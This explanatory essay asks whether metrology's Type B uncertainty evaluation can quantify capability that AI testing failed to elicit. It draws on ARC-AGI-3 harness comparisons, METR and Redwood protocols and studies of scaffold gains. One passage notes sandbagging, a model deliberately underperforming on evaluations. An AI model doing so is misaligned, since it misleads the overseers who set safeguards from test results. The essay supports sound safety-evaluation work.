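# Can expert judgment put a number on AI capability that testing did not elicit?

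## What is an elicitation shortfall, and what would a Type B allowance for it be?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as write working software, break into a network or solve an unfamiliar puzzle. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. The results affect decisions about safeguards, because several developers have tied stricter precautions to thresholds of dangerous capability.

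A model's test score depends partly on the testers' work. They write the prompt and run the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory. They may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data or tasks, and they decide how much computation it may spend on an answer. All this work of getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. The elicitation shortfall is the difference between what the testers got the model to do and what somebody with better methods or more time might get it to do.

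When measurement laboratories know about an effect but have not measured it, they routinely have an experienced person judge how large it could be and express that judgment as a probability distribution. They then include the distribution in the stated uncertainty of their result. The international reference, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), calls this Type B evaluation. A joint committee of eight international organisations issues the GUM as JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Applying Type B evaluation to elicitation is an untested proposal.

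### One model, twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports results for one model under two scaffolds (ARC Prize calls them harnesses) and six settings of reasoning effort. A model scores higher if it solves a game in fewer moves relative to people.

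| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games are the same throughout. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter than it does with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored much lower at "low" effort than at "none", so a tester cannot assume that more computation raises the score.

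OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the mechanism two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. With reasoning retained and old material summarised, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this finding because the two settings belong to its own product, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra also support it.

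Tools can also affect results. In a third harness, Astra could execute code, and it wrote map parsers, search algorithms and small libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter. Fine-tuning and prompts can affect results too. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, ran a simple agent on successive versions of GPT-4, and its success rate rose from 5% on the raw pre-trained model to 30% after OpenAI's further training. Two publicly available agents, with different prompts and scaffolding, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one on the same model.

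Evaluators usually treat a test result as a lower bound for this reason. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves the capability is there, while a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, also regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). However, a model that has memorised the answers scores above its real ability, and a score is a bound only for the kind of tasks tested.

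### The shortfall as a measurand

In metrology, the measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. JCGM requires a laboratory to specify the measurand completely enough that it has one value at the accuracy the laboratory needs. In the committee's example, a laboratory measuring a steel bar about a metre long to the nearest millimetre can specify the measurand as "the length of the bar". If it needs the length to the nearest micrometre, it must also state the temperature and pressure, because the bar's length changes slightly with each.

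The elicitation shortfall is the difference between the capability a test measured and the capability a specified actor could obtain from the same model with specified means by a specified date. It has a value only after someone specifies the actor, the budget, the access to the model's weights, the date and the set of tasks.

The size of Astra's shortfall depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the actor is an OpenAI customer on the day of the test, with access to the adapter's features, and the task set is ARC-AGI-3, then the best Standard score falls short by at least 37.2 points, a figure that comes mostly from measurement. If the actor is instead a group that has stolen the weights and has six months to fine-tune them, measuring what the group might gain would require harder tasks, because the adapter's best score is already only a tenth of a point below the maximum. ARC Prize's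 own question is how models compare under one minimal interface. That makes the interface part of the definition, so the answer is 62.7% and there is no shortfall.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in the academic literature, says that a claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. The omission is common, and NIST, the US standards institute, acknowledges that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". For example, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the higher figure came from the adapter and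 the lower one from the Standard harness. JCGM warns of this kind of discrepancy between laboratories that believe they are measuring the same thing.

JCGM's list of the sources of uncertainty begins with incomplete definition of the measurand, the quantity being measured. Its example is the thickness of a sheet of material. If nobody has specified where on the sheet to measure, different spots give different values, and all of them fit the definition. The laboratory can estimate the spread by measuring at several places, but it can reduce the spread only by defining the measurand more fully, not by using a better micrometer.

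The value of "the model's full capability" varies with the actor, budget and date, just as a measurement of the sheet varies from spot to spot. But the sheet has edges, whereas the possible ways of eliciting a model include methods that nobody has invented, and a sample of today's methods guarantees nothing about those. Full capability in this sense has no single value to measure, and nobody can defend an upper bound for it except the trivial one that a score cannot exceed 100%. JCGM did not have AI in mind, so this is an application of its rule, but Barnett and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds when they argue that no principled method can tell whether testers have elicited a capability optimally.

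An evaluator can still ask for the shortfall of a particular actor, or for a series of shortfalls. When a quantity depends on a parameter such as time, JCGM treats the dependence as a set of measurands, so an evaluator could state one shortfall for the day of the test and others for six and twelve months later.

### Fixing the actor

The actor is probably the hardest item to pin down, and two organisations have gone about it in different ways.

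METR (2024) gives example guidelines for estimating the capability that someone could reach with moderate elicitation effort, without making the evaluator do all of that work. Testers begin with basic elicitation and then read the failed runs. Some failures are spurious, meaning that a small fix would prevent them on almost any task. For example, the model may have refused on ethical grounds, or a bug may have cut off the instructions. Testers fix these problems or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Testers try to eliminate it on a separate set of practice tasks, and if it recurs in the final test, they count it as a failure. METR also describes an intermediate category, tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task may worsen performance on another, and gives testers some choice in how to handle them.

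At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score. The implied actor is therefore a competent second team that does not have to struggle much. METR specifies no budget or date for that team. It acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and that its advice was informed guesswork.

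Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a test in which the developer replaces the untrusted person with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as that person. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors in place of lone-wolf terrorists. The red team has more people than the likely pool of such terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. Whether the test bounds the risk then depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill, which outsiders can debate using evidence.

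The method works for a deployment that does not change. Scaffolds and training methods improve, so the red team has to repeat the test periodically. Retesting protects people only while the weights stay on secure servers, where the developer can react. Once the weights are public, the actor could be almost anyone, and Redwood doubts that a developer can produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community".

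Redwood's approach defines the measurand better because it specifies an attacker. If the red team is stronger than that attacker, the shortfall is zero or less and the evaluator needs no allowance. The evaluator must still judge how the two teams compare. An allowance becomes relevant when the red team had three weeks and the attacker will have a year, which is closer to the situation METR wrote for. Under METR's procedure, if testers have counted spurious failures as successes, the score already includes part of the correction, and an allowance that covers the same fixes will count them twice.

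Neither way of choosing a human actor accounts for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Redwood handles sandbagging under a separate kind of elicitation, in which evaluators ask what a model might do in deployment that it did not do in the test. Comparing team sizes does not help answer that question, so an allowance for a human attacker does not cover sandbagging.

### Scales for stating a gain

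Suppose someone has fixed all five items. The size of the shortfall still depends on the unit.

A shortfall measured in percentage points, the obvious unit, depends heavily on the mix of tasks. METR chose its tasks partly because it expected them to separate the agents it was testing, and warned that this may inflate the differences. Large improvements near the top of the scale also add few points. A model that goes from solving 98% of tasks to 99.9% cuts its failures twentyfold but gains less than two points.

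A time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time, and an elicitation gain multiplies it. METR's (2024) example evaluation protocol uses a related score. It sorts tasks into seven levels, each with tasks four times as long as those in the one below, then adds up the success rates for the levels and converts the sum into hours. On that scale, gaining ten percentage points on each of five levels doubles the horizon.

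The multiplier does not show which task lengths the gain came from. One of METR's illustrative profiles has a horizon of 8.2 hours and solves no task longer than 16 hours. Another has a horizon of 2.8 hours and fails some tasks that take several minutes, but solves a fifth of the month-long ones. If the danger lies in month-long projects, the second model is more worrying despite its shorter horizon. METR concedes that human working time is not a great measure of how difficult a task is for models or how relevant it is to risk.

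A third scale converts the gain into training compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* defines the compute-equivalent gain as the multiplier on training compute that would have produced the same performance. A scaffold with a gain of five lifts a model to the level of one trained with five times the compute. This allows fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds to be compared with larger training runs. But it requires knowing how performance varies with compute, and one number again covers tasks on which the gains may differ widely.

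The models used for comparison also need eliciting. METR encountered this problem with a cruder unit of the same type, the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It had put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents, so it may have overestimated the gap, which would make an elicitation gain measured in that unit look too small.

### Correction, uncertainty, and the two types

JCGM distinguishes a correction from the uncertainty of that correction. In its example, a voltmeter reads low because it disturbs the circuit it measures. The laboratory calculates how much too low the reading is and adds that amount back, which is the correction. (A correction can also be a multiplying factor, as it would be for a time horizon.) The electrical values used in the calculation are inexact, so the correction is uncertain. The laboratory states this uncertainty as a standard deviation, the usual measure of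 spread, and calls it a standard uncertainty.

Under-elicitation resembles the voltmeter. It pushes the result in one direction, and running the test again in the same way does not remove it.

A standard uncertainty can come from a Type A evaluation, which is a statistical analysis of repeated observations, such as the scatter in a model's scores over fifty runs of the same tasks. It can also come from a Type B evaluation, which uses any other information, such as earlier data, handbooks or experience, to arrive at an assumed distribution that expresses the evaluator's degree of belief. JCGM gives both the same standing and combines them by the same rule. The type depends on how someone got the number, so the same effect can be Type A in one case and Type B in another. For example, if ten teams had each spent a month trying to improve one model's score, the scatter of their gains would support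 a Type A figure, but without those data the figure is Type B.

A Type B allowance for elicitation would therefore be a judged correction, with its standard uncertainty, for a fully specified shortfall. In an invented example, an expert might multiply the measured time horizon by 1.5, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 on that factor, to estimate what ten skilled engineers with ordinary customer access and a million dollars could elicit by April 2027. Both figures would come from the expert's lower and upper bounds, converted using simple arithmetic from the GUM.

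The GUM only partly fits this case. JCGM wrote it mainly for well-defined physical quantities, and a benchmark score is not one. JCGM also expects a Type B evaluation to rest on "a pool of comparatively reliable information", and accepts that nobody can allow for a systematic effect they have not recognised. Testers recognise that under-elicitation happens but do not know what the next elicitation method will be, so it is arguable whether they have recognised the effect in JCGM's sense.

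An allowance also differs from a safety margin. JCGM rejects uncertainties that a laboratory has deliberately inflated to be safe. It calls for the best estimate, to which users may then apply a stated factor of their own. METR's margin is meant to be protective from the start, whereas with a Type B allowance, whoever sets the threshold would add the caution.

### Why a number, and whether anyone has published one

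A decision-maker needs an estimate of the elicitation shortfall only when a model's measured capability is near a threshold. In its 2024 protocol, METR judged that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. That figure is old, but it illustrates the point. A model measured at five minutes would need a twelvefold gain to reach one hour, and a model measured at ten hours is over the threshold whatever the shortfall. A model measured at fifty minutes needs a gain of only a fifth, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much the testers missed, and a decision-maker can't act on a result of "fifty minutes or more" alone.

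More testing of the same kind does not measure the shortfall either. METR advises evaluators who need to be 95% confident to repeat the runs until the confidence interval lies below the threshold. But repetition only narrows the interval around the score that this particular elicitation produces. If a better scaffold would add twenty minutes, an interval from 48 to 52 minutes understates what the model can do. METR's protocol therefore has the developer adjust the score, for example to allow for some number of months of further elicitation, before comparing it with the threshold. METR gave no general values for turning scores into precautions because it had none it felt able to defend.

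As of October 2026, no evaluator appears to have published a Type B budget for elicitation, meaning a table that lists the shortfall among the sources of uncertainty with its size, assumed distribution and contribution to the total. A laboratory may well have an unpublished one. The published work on uncertainty is mostly statistical. NIST has modelled how far scores on a fixed benchmark carry over to similar questions, using 22 language models and three benchmarks, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* offers a statistical framework for layered evaluation data. On elicitation itself, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, includes running elicitation experiments in its best-practice document on automated evaluations. METR comes closest to a Type B budget because it has an adjustment step, gives rough experimental estimates of the gains and declares the margin sufficient,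 but it does not give an assumed distribution or a standard uncertainty.

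## How does the GUM turn an expert's bounds into a standard uncertainty?

An expert gives a lower and an upper bound for a quantity and states how sure they are that the value lies between them. The evaluator takes the midpoint as the best estimate and half the distance between the bounds as the half-width, a. To get the standard uncertainty, u, the evaluator multiplies the half-width by a number that depends on how sure the expert is and on the shape of the assumed distribution.

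These rules are in clause 4.3 of the GUM and are not about to change. According to BIPM's *JCGM Working Group on the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, the working group still maintains the 2008 text and has circulated one draft amendment. JCGM's draft, dated July 2025, covers non-linear measurement models and does not change clause 4.3.

### What the expert draws on

JCGM's pool of information includes earlier data, experience, handbooks, manufacturers' specifications and calibration certificates. Less information is available for elicitation. An expert may know how much earlier models gained from a better scaffold and may have built several scaffolds, but nobody issues calibration certificates for scaffolds.

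JCGM holds that using the pool of information well is a skill people can learn with practice. It also holds that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, especially when the Type A evaluation rests on few observations. Small samples give poor estimates of spread. A standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from three observations by 52%. Whether an expert's judgment gives a better estimate depends on the expert, and practice helps only if experts later find out how good their judgments were.

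### Quoted figures and stated odds

Sometimes another laboratory has already stated an uncertainty, and the evaluator only has to convert it. One of JCGM's examples is a one-kilogram steel mass whose certificate gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level". Dividing by three gives a standard uncertainty of 80 micrograms. If the certificate gives a level of confidence instead, the evaluator assumes a normal distribution (the bell curve) unless told otherwise, and divides by 1.64 for 90%, 1.96 for 95% or 2.58 for 99%. A resistor with a quoted uncertainty of 129 micro-ohms at 99% therefore has a standard uncertainty of 50 micro-ohms.

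The GUM treats an expert's own odds the same way. In its example, a machinist estimates an even chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 millimetres long, so the half-width, a, is 0.04 mm. Half of a normal distribution lies within about two-thirds of a standard deviation of the mean, so the standard uncertainty is u = 1.48a, or about 0.06 mm.

If the expert judges that the value has about a two in three chance of lying within the range, the standard uncertainty u equals the range's half-width a, because about 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The exact multiplier for two-thirds is 1.033, but JCGM advises against using it because the extra digits would make the expert's "about two out of three" look more precise than it was.

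### Bounds the expert is practically certain of

Often an expert can say only that the value almost certainly lies between two bounds and has no reason to favour any part of the range. The GUM then assumes a rectangular distribution, in which every value between the bounds is equally likely and values outside them have zero probability.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the midpoint is zero, the range runs from −a to +a. The total probability must equal one, so the height of the rectangle is 1/(2a). The variance is the integral of x²/(2a) from −a to +a, which is a²/3. The standard uncertainty u is therefore a/√3, or about 0.58a.

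JCGM applies this to the thermal expansion of copper. A handbook gives the coefficient as 16.52 × 10⁻⁶ per degree Celsius and states only that the error "should not exceed" 0.40 × 10⁻⁶. The evaluator treats every value from 16.12 × 10⁻⁶ to 16.92 × 10⁻⁶ as equally likely and divides 0.40 × 10⁻⁶ by √3, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.23 × 10⁻⁶ per degree. JCGM warns against using the maximum error itself, here 0.40 × 10⁻⁶, as a standard deviation, because the combined uncertainty would then have no clear meaning.

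A rectangular distribution has sharp edges, which are often unrealistic. Few experts who rule out 105 °C believe that 103.9 °C is as likely as 100 °C. The GUM therefore allows a trapezoid, with a flat top and sloping sides. If β is the width of the top divided by the width of the base, the variance is a²(1 + β²)/6. The variance falls from a²/3 when β = 1 (a rectangle) to a²/6 when β = 0 (a triangle), so u for the triangle is a/√6, or about 0.41a.

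A normal distribution has no bounds, but 99.73% of it lies within three standard deviations of the mean. If the expert's bounds mark that range, u = a/3.

The table applies these rules to JCGM's example of a temperature between 96 and 104 °C, so a is 4 °C. The last column applies them to an invented judgment that better elicitation methods would multiply a model's time horizon by 1.2 to 1.8, so a is 0.3.

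| What the expert means by the bounds | Assumed shape | u | 96 to 104 °C | Factor of 1.2 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance | Normal | 1.48a | 5.9 °C | 0.44 |
| Two chances in three | Normal | a | 4.0 °C | 0.30 |
| Nine chances in ten | Normal | a/1.64 | 2.4 °C | 0.18 |
| Practically certain, no value favoured | Rectangular | a/√3 | 2.3 °C | 0.17 |
| Practically certain, middle likelier | Triangular | a/√6 | 1.6 °C | 0.12 |
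| 99.73% limits | Normal | a/3 | 1.3 °C | 0.10 |

JCGM remarks that the variances in the last three rows are "surprisingly similar", given how much more information some of the shapes require. The rectangle requires only the two bounds. The triangle also requires a reason to think central values are more likely, and the normal distribution requires knowing roughly how probability falls towards the limits. Yet the standard uncertainties differ by only a factor of 1.7, from 1.3 to 2.3 °C.

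The upper rows differ much more. The same two bounds give a standard uncertainty of 0.10 on the elicitation factor if the expert was nearly certain that the value lay between them, and 0.44 if the expert meant an even chance. An evaluator who asks for "a range" without asking how sure the expert is can therefore introduce a larger error than by choosing the wrong distribution shape. The choice between a rectangular distribution and a normal distribution with 90% limits hardly matters.

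JCGM also models slightly vague bounds, by combining the main rectangular distribution with a second, narrower one. Even if the second's half-width is 30% of the first's, the standard uncertainty u rises by less than 5%. But this adjustment doesn't help if the expert's range is far too narrow. If the range should have been twice as wide, u should have been twice as large.

All these rules put the best estimate in the middle of the range. JCGM has a separate approximation for cases where it lies off-centre.

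### Choosing the rectangle for caution

NIST's *Evaluating uncertainty components* calls the rectangular distribution "a reasonable default model" when there is no other information. For the same bounds, it gives a larger standard uncertainty than a triangular distribution or a normal distribution with bounds at three standard deviations, so some laboratories choose it as the cautious option.

*A study of Type B uncertainties associated with the photoelectric effect* (Valdes-Cortez, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) did this for computer simulations of radiation dose. The simulations matter for brachytherapy, a cancer treatment in which doctors place a radiation source in or next to the tumour. At low photon energies, the dose depends heavily on how likely atoms are to absorb a photon, and physicists disagree about whether to apply a particular correction to those probabilities. Some experiments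 agree better with the corrected values and others with the uncorrected ones.

The team simulated a point source at the centre of a sphere of water, using three codes and both versions of the probabilities. Simulating more photons had already reduced the statistical uncertainty to 0.1% or less, but could not show which version was right. So the team took the highest and lowest results as the bounds. It had no further information about where the true value lay between them, and assumed a rectangular distribution as "the more conservative option".

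For photons between 15 and 45 kiloelectronvolts, at the shallow depths that matter in treatment, the two versions differed by at most 2 to 3%. Half of that is 1 to 1.5%. Dividing by √3 and multiplying by a coverage factor of 2 gives 1.2 to 1.7%, the uncertainty that Valdes-Cortez and colleagues recommend for energies below 50 kiloelectronvolts. A triangular distribution would have given about 0.8 to 1.2%.

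The dose study assumes that the truth lies between the two versions, which is plausible when they are rival accounts of the same physics. An evaluator could copy the procedure by running a model under two good scaffolds and treating the scores as bounds, but they do not bound what the model can do, because a third scaffold may score higher than both.

The rectangle is also cautious only compared with other shapes on the same bounds. It assigns no probability to values outside them, so it does not protect against an upper bound that the expert set too low. If there is reason to expect values near the bounds to be less likely, JCGM suggests the triangle instead of the rectangle, as a prudent compromise. An evaluator who believes middle values are more likely but still uses the rectangle adds an unstated safety margin.

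### Adding a judged term to a measured one

To combine Type A and Type B terms, the evaluator squares each standard uncertainty, adds the squares and takes the square root, because the variances of independent quantities add. If the quantities are correlated, the sum needs a further term. The evaluator must also not count the same scatter twice.

JCGM's example is a digital voltmeter used 20 months after calibration. Repeated readings average 0.928571 volts, with a Type A standard uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The manufacturer's specification for the second year allows an error of 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the one-volt range, which comes to 15 microvolts. JCGM treats this as the half-width of a rectangular distribution, so the Type B standard uncertainty is 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts. The combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(144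 + 75), or about 15 microvolts. Adding the two uncertainties directly would have given almost 21.

The voltmeter may read high or low, so the best estimate of the correction is zero and the reading does not change. An elicitation allowance changes the result as well as its uncertainty. Suppose testers measure a time horizon of 50 minutes, with a standard uncertainty of one minute from repeated runs, and the expert is practically certain that better elicitation would multiply it by between 1.2 and 1.8. A rectangular distribution over that range gives a correction factor of 1.5 with a standard uncertainty of 0.17, so the corrected horizon is 75 minutes.

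The GUM weights each input's uncertainty by how much the result changes when that input changes. The uncertainty of the factor contributes 0.17 × 50, or about 8.7 minutes, and the scatter of the runs contributes 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 minutes. The combined standard uncertainty is about 8.8 minutes, hardly more than the judged factor contributes alone, so in this example repeating the runs would barely reduce it.

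According to NIST, the range within one standard uncertainty of the mean covers about 58% of a rectangular distribution, 65% of a triangular one and 68% of a normal one, so many plausible values fall outside it. For wider coverage, a laboratory multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually 2 for roughly 95%. Here that gives 75 plus or minus 18 minutes, or 57 to 93.

This interval is slightly too wide, because the expert's bounds, applied to a horizon of 50 minutes, run only from 60 to 90 minutes. The factor of 2 is based on the assumption that the combined distribution is roughly normal, which is reasonable when several terms of similar size contribute to it but fails when one rectangular distribution dominates. JCGM acknowledges the problem and advises treating such cases individually, for instance by combining the distributions themselves. For a rectangular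 distribution alone, the coverage factor for 95% is 1.65, which gives about 61 to 89 minutes.

### Doubt about the judgment itself

The calculation so far treats the expert's bounds as exactly right. JCGM calls this common practice and defends it because people usually choose bounds so wide that the value is extremely unlikely to fall outside them. If an evaluator doubts the figure for u, JCGM describes a way to include that doubt in the final interval.

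The GUM uses degrees of freedom to express how much information a standard deviation is based on. The mean of n repeated observations has n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a Type B term, someone judges the relative uncertainty r of the standard uncertainty u, and the degrees of freedom are 1/(2r²). A standard uncertainty that is reliable to within 25% has eight degrees of freedom, and one that is reliable only to within 50% has two, the same as a standard deviation calculated from three observations. The GUM describes r as subjective.

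The evaluator then uses the Welch–Satterthwaite formula to calculate effective degrees of freedom for the whole result. This means raising each term to the fourth power, dividing it by its own degrees of freedom, and adding up the results, then dividing the fourth power of the combined standard uncertainty by that sum. The coverage factor comes from the t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and it grows as the effective degrees of freedom fall.

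In one of JCGM's worked examples, a laboratory measures the length of a 50 mm steel gauge by comparing it with a standard. The two should be at the same temperature but could differ by up to 0.05 °C, and the laboratory considers that bound only 50% reliable. The temperature difference contributes just over a quarter of the total variance and better-known terms contribute the rest, so the result still has 16 effective degrees of freedom. This raises the coverage factor for a 99% interval from the normal distribution's 2.58 to 2.92, which widens the interval from about plus or minus 82 nanometres to plus or minus 93.

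The same doubt has a much larger effect when the judged term makes up nearly all of the uncertainty. In the time-horizon example, treating the expert's u as reliable to within 25% leaves about eight effective degrees of freedom and a 95% coverage factor of 2.31. The interval becomes 55 to 95 minutes, only a little wider than before. At 50%, the effective degrees of freedom fall to two, the coverage factor rises to 4.30 and the interval runs from 37 to 113 minutes. The lower end is then well below the 50 minutes the model already achieved in the test, although the expert was judging only how much better elicitation would add. JCGM describes the method as an approximation that requires a normally distributed result, and it is clearly a poor one here. But the example shows how much the width of the interval depends on a second judgment about how reliable the expert's u is.

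### When judgment should give way to data

In a note to the rectangular rule, JCGM says "it is prudent to obtain additional data" when a term of this kind contributes significantly to the total uncertainty. The rectangular term accounts for about a third of the variance in the voltmeter example and 97% in the time-horizon example, so the note applies much more strongly to the time-horizon example. JCGM ends its discussion of Type B evaluation with a more general instruction to base evaluations on quantitative data as far as possible.

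For uncertainty about a method of measurement, JCGM suggests having different laboratories measure the same quantity, or having one laboratory measure it by different methods. An evaluator could give a second team the same model and a few weeks to beat the first score with its own scaffold. If the second team reaches 70 minutes where the first reached 50, using methods within the actor's specified means, the true factor is at least about 1.4, apart from scatter between runs, and the expert's lower bound of 1.2 can be raised. But failing to reach 90 minutes would not confirm the upper bound.

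## How large have measured gains from scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning been?

An expert setting bounds on how much capability testing missed will look first at how much earlier models gained from better elicitation. The most useful studies keep the model and tasks fixed, change the elicitation, and repeat the same test to measure how much the score varies by chance. Few studies do all of this. Their results range from no detectable gain to a sevenfold longer time horizon, and many of the largest gains came from fixing something that was wrong or missing in the first test.

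### METR's 2024 experiment

METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4 used 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, cloning a web game or estimating an unfamiliar quantity. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight. Only three tasks, with 3% of the weight, involved hacking or machine learning.

With METR's simplest scaffold, the success rate rose from 5 ± 2% for the raw pre-trained GPT-4 to 30 ± 6% for the version OpenAI released in June 2023. (METR calculated these 95% intervals by resampling the tasks.) METR puts the gain from OpenAI's further training at 26 percentage points, slightly more than the rounded scores imply. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold raised the success rate by about as much.

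METR then kept the June 2023 model fixed and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among the eight. With all these changes, the success rate rose from 30 ± 6% to 38 ± 6%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Treating the two intervals as independent gives a gain of 8 ± 8.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no gain to about 16 points. The agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison might narrow that range.

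METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's capability dramatically once the developer has competently fine-tuned the model to act in steps. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and gave reasons why its figures could be too high or too low.

The measured gains may be too high because of how METR picked its tasks. For some task families, it first ran an agent on a few tasks and kept the family only if the agent solved at least one. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and better prompts would have reduced the 26-point gain.

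These figures may be too low because the tasks were not particularly about dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had probably done less to improve GPT-4 on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, which offered a limited kind of training. It also left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on recordings of people doing similar tasks. The 8-point figure therefore describes what one small outside team achieved without the weights, and it is weaker evidence of what a thief who has them could achieve.

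### Gains in units of training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques from other researchers' papers and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests is therefore more than 20.

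Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Tools gave gains ranging from more than 13 to more than 43, depending on the tool and the test. Asking the model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, and one coding scaffold gave a gain of more than 10. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but some techniques made each answer 100 times more expensive to produce.

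The gains varied widely even for a single technique. Training a model on human demonstrations and preferences improved its results on tests of following instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but it brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks. An expert who averaged these two results would get a number that does not describe the gain on either kind of test.

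Most of the figures are lower bounds without uncertainty intervals. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they lack high confidence in any single estimate, though they consider the estimates informative taken together. They relied largely on the papers that introduced each technique, and techniques that fail are seldom published. Developers have since built several of these techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into the models themselves, so an expert who added those gains to a 2026 model would be counting them twice.

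The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) nevertheless cites gains in this range, equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute, as a reason for running elicitation experiments in its work on cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse.

### Swapping one working scaffold for another

Newer comparisons mostly test whether a different scaffold helps a model that its developer has already trained to work as an agent. Critics had objected that METR measured time horizons with its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding products in which Anthropic and OpenAI have invested heavily. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and reports no significant difference for either model. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Claude Code outperformed METR's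 scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%.

The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage. They are designed for a user who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. METR's adaptation of both products was also rough. The researcher thought that small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, could improve results moderately.

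In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run unchanged, while changing the model altered 26%.

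On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared three scaffolds in pairs on each of four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. A single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

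Other 2026 studies found similarly small scaffold effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points on the same model, and only the largest difference had an interval that excluded zero. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, and the model explained 2.7%. If about half of the attempts succeed, those shares correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 points between scaffolds and 8 points between models. Across a wider collection of benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a range of 0.087 for scaffold effects and 0.451 for model effects on the raw score scale.

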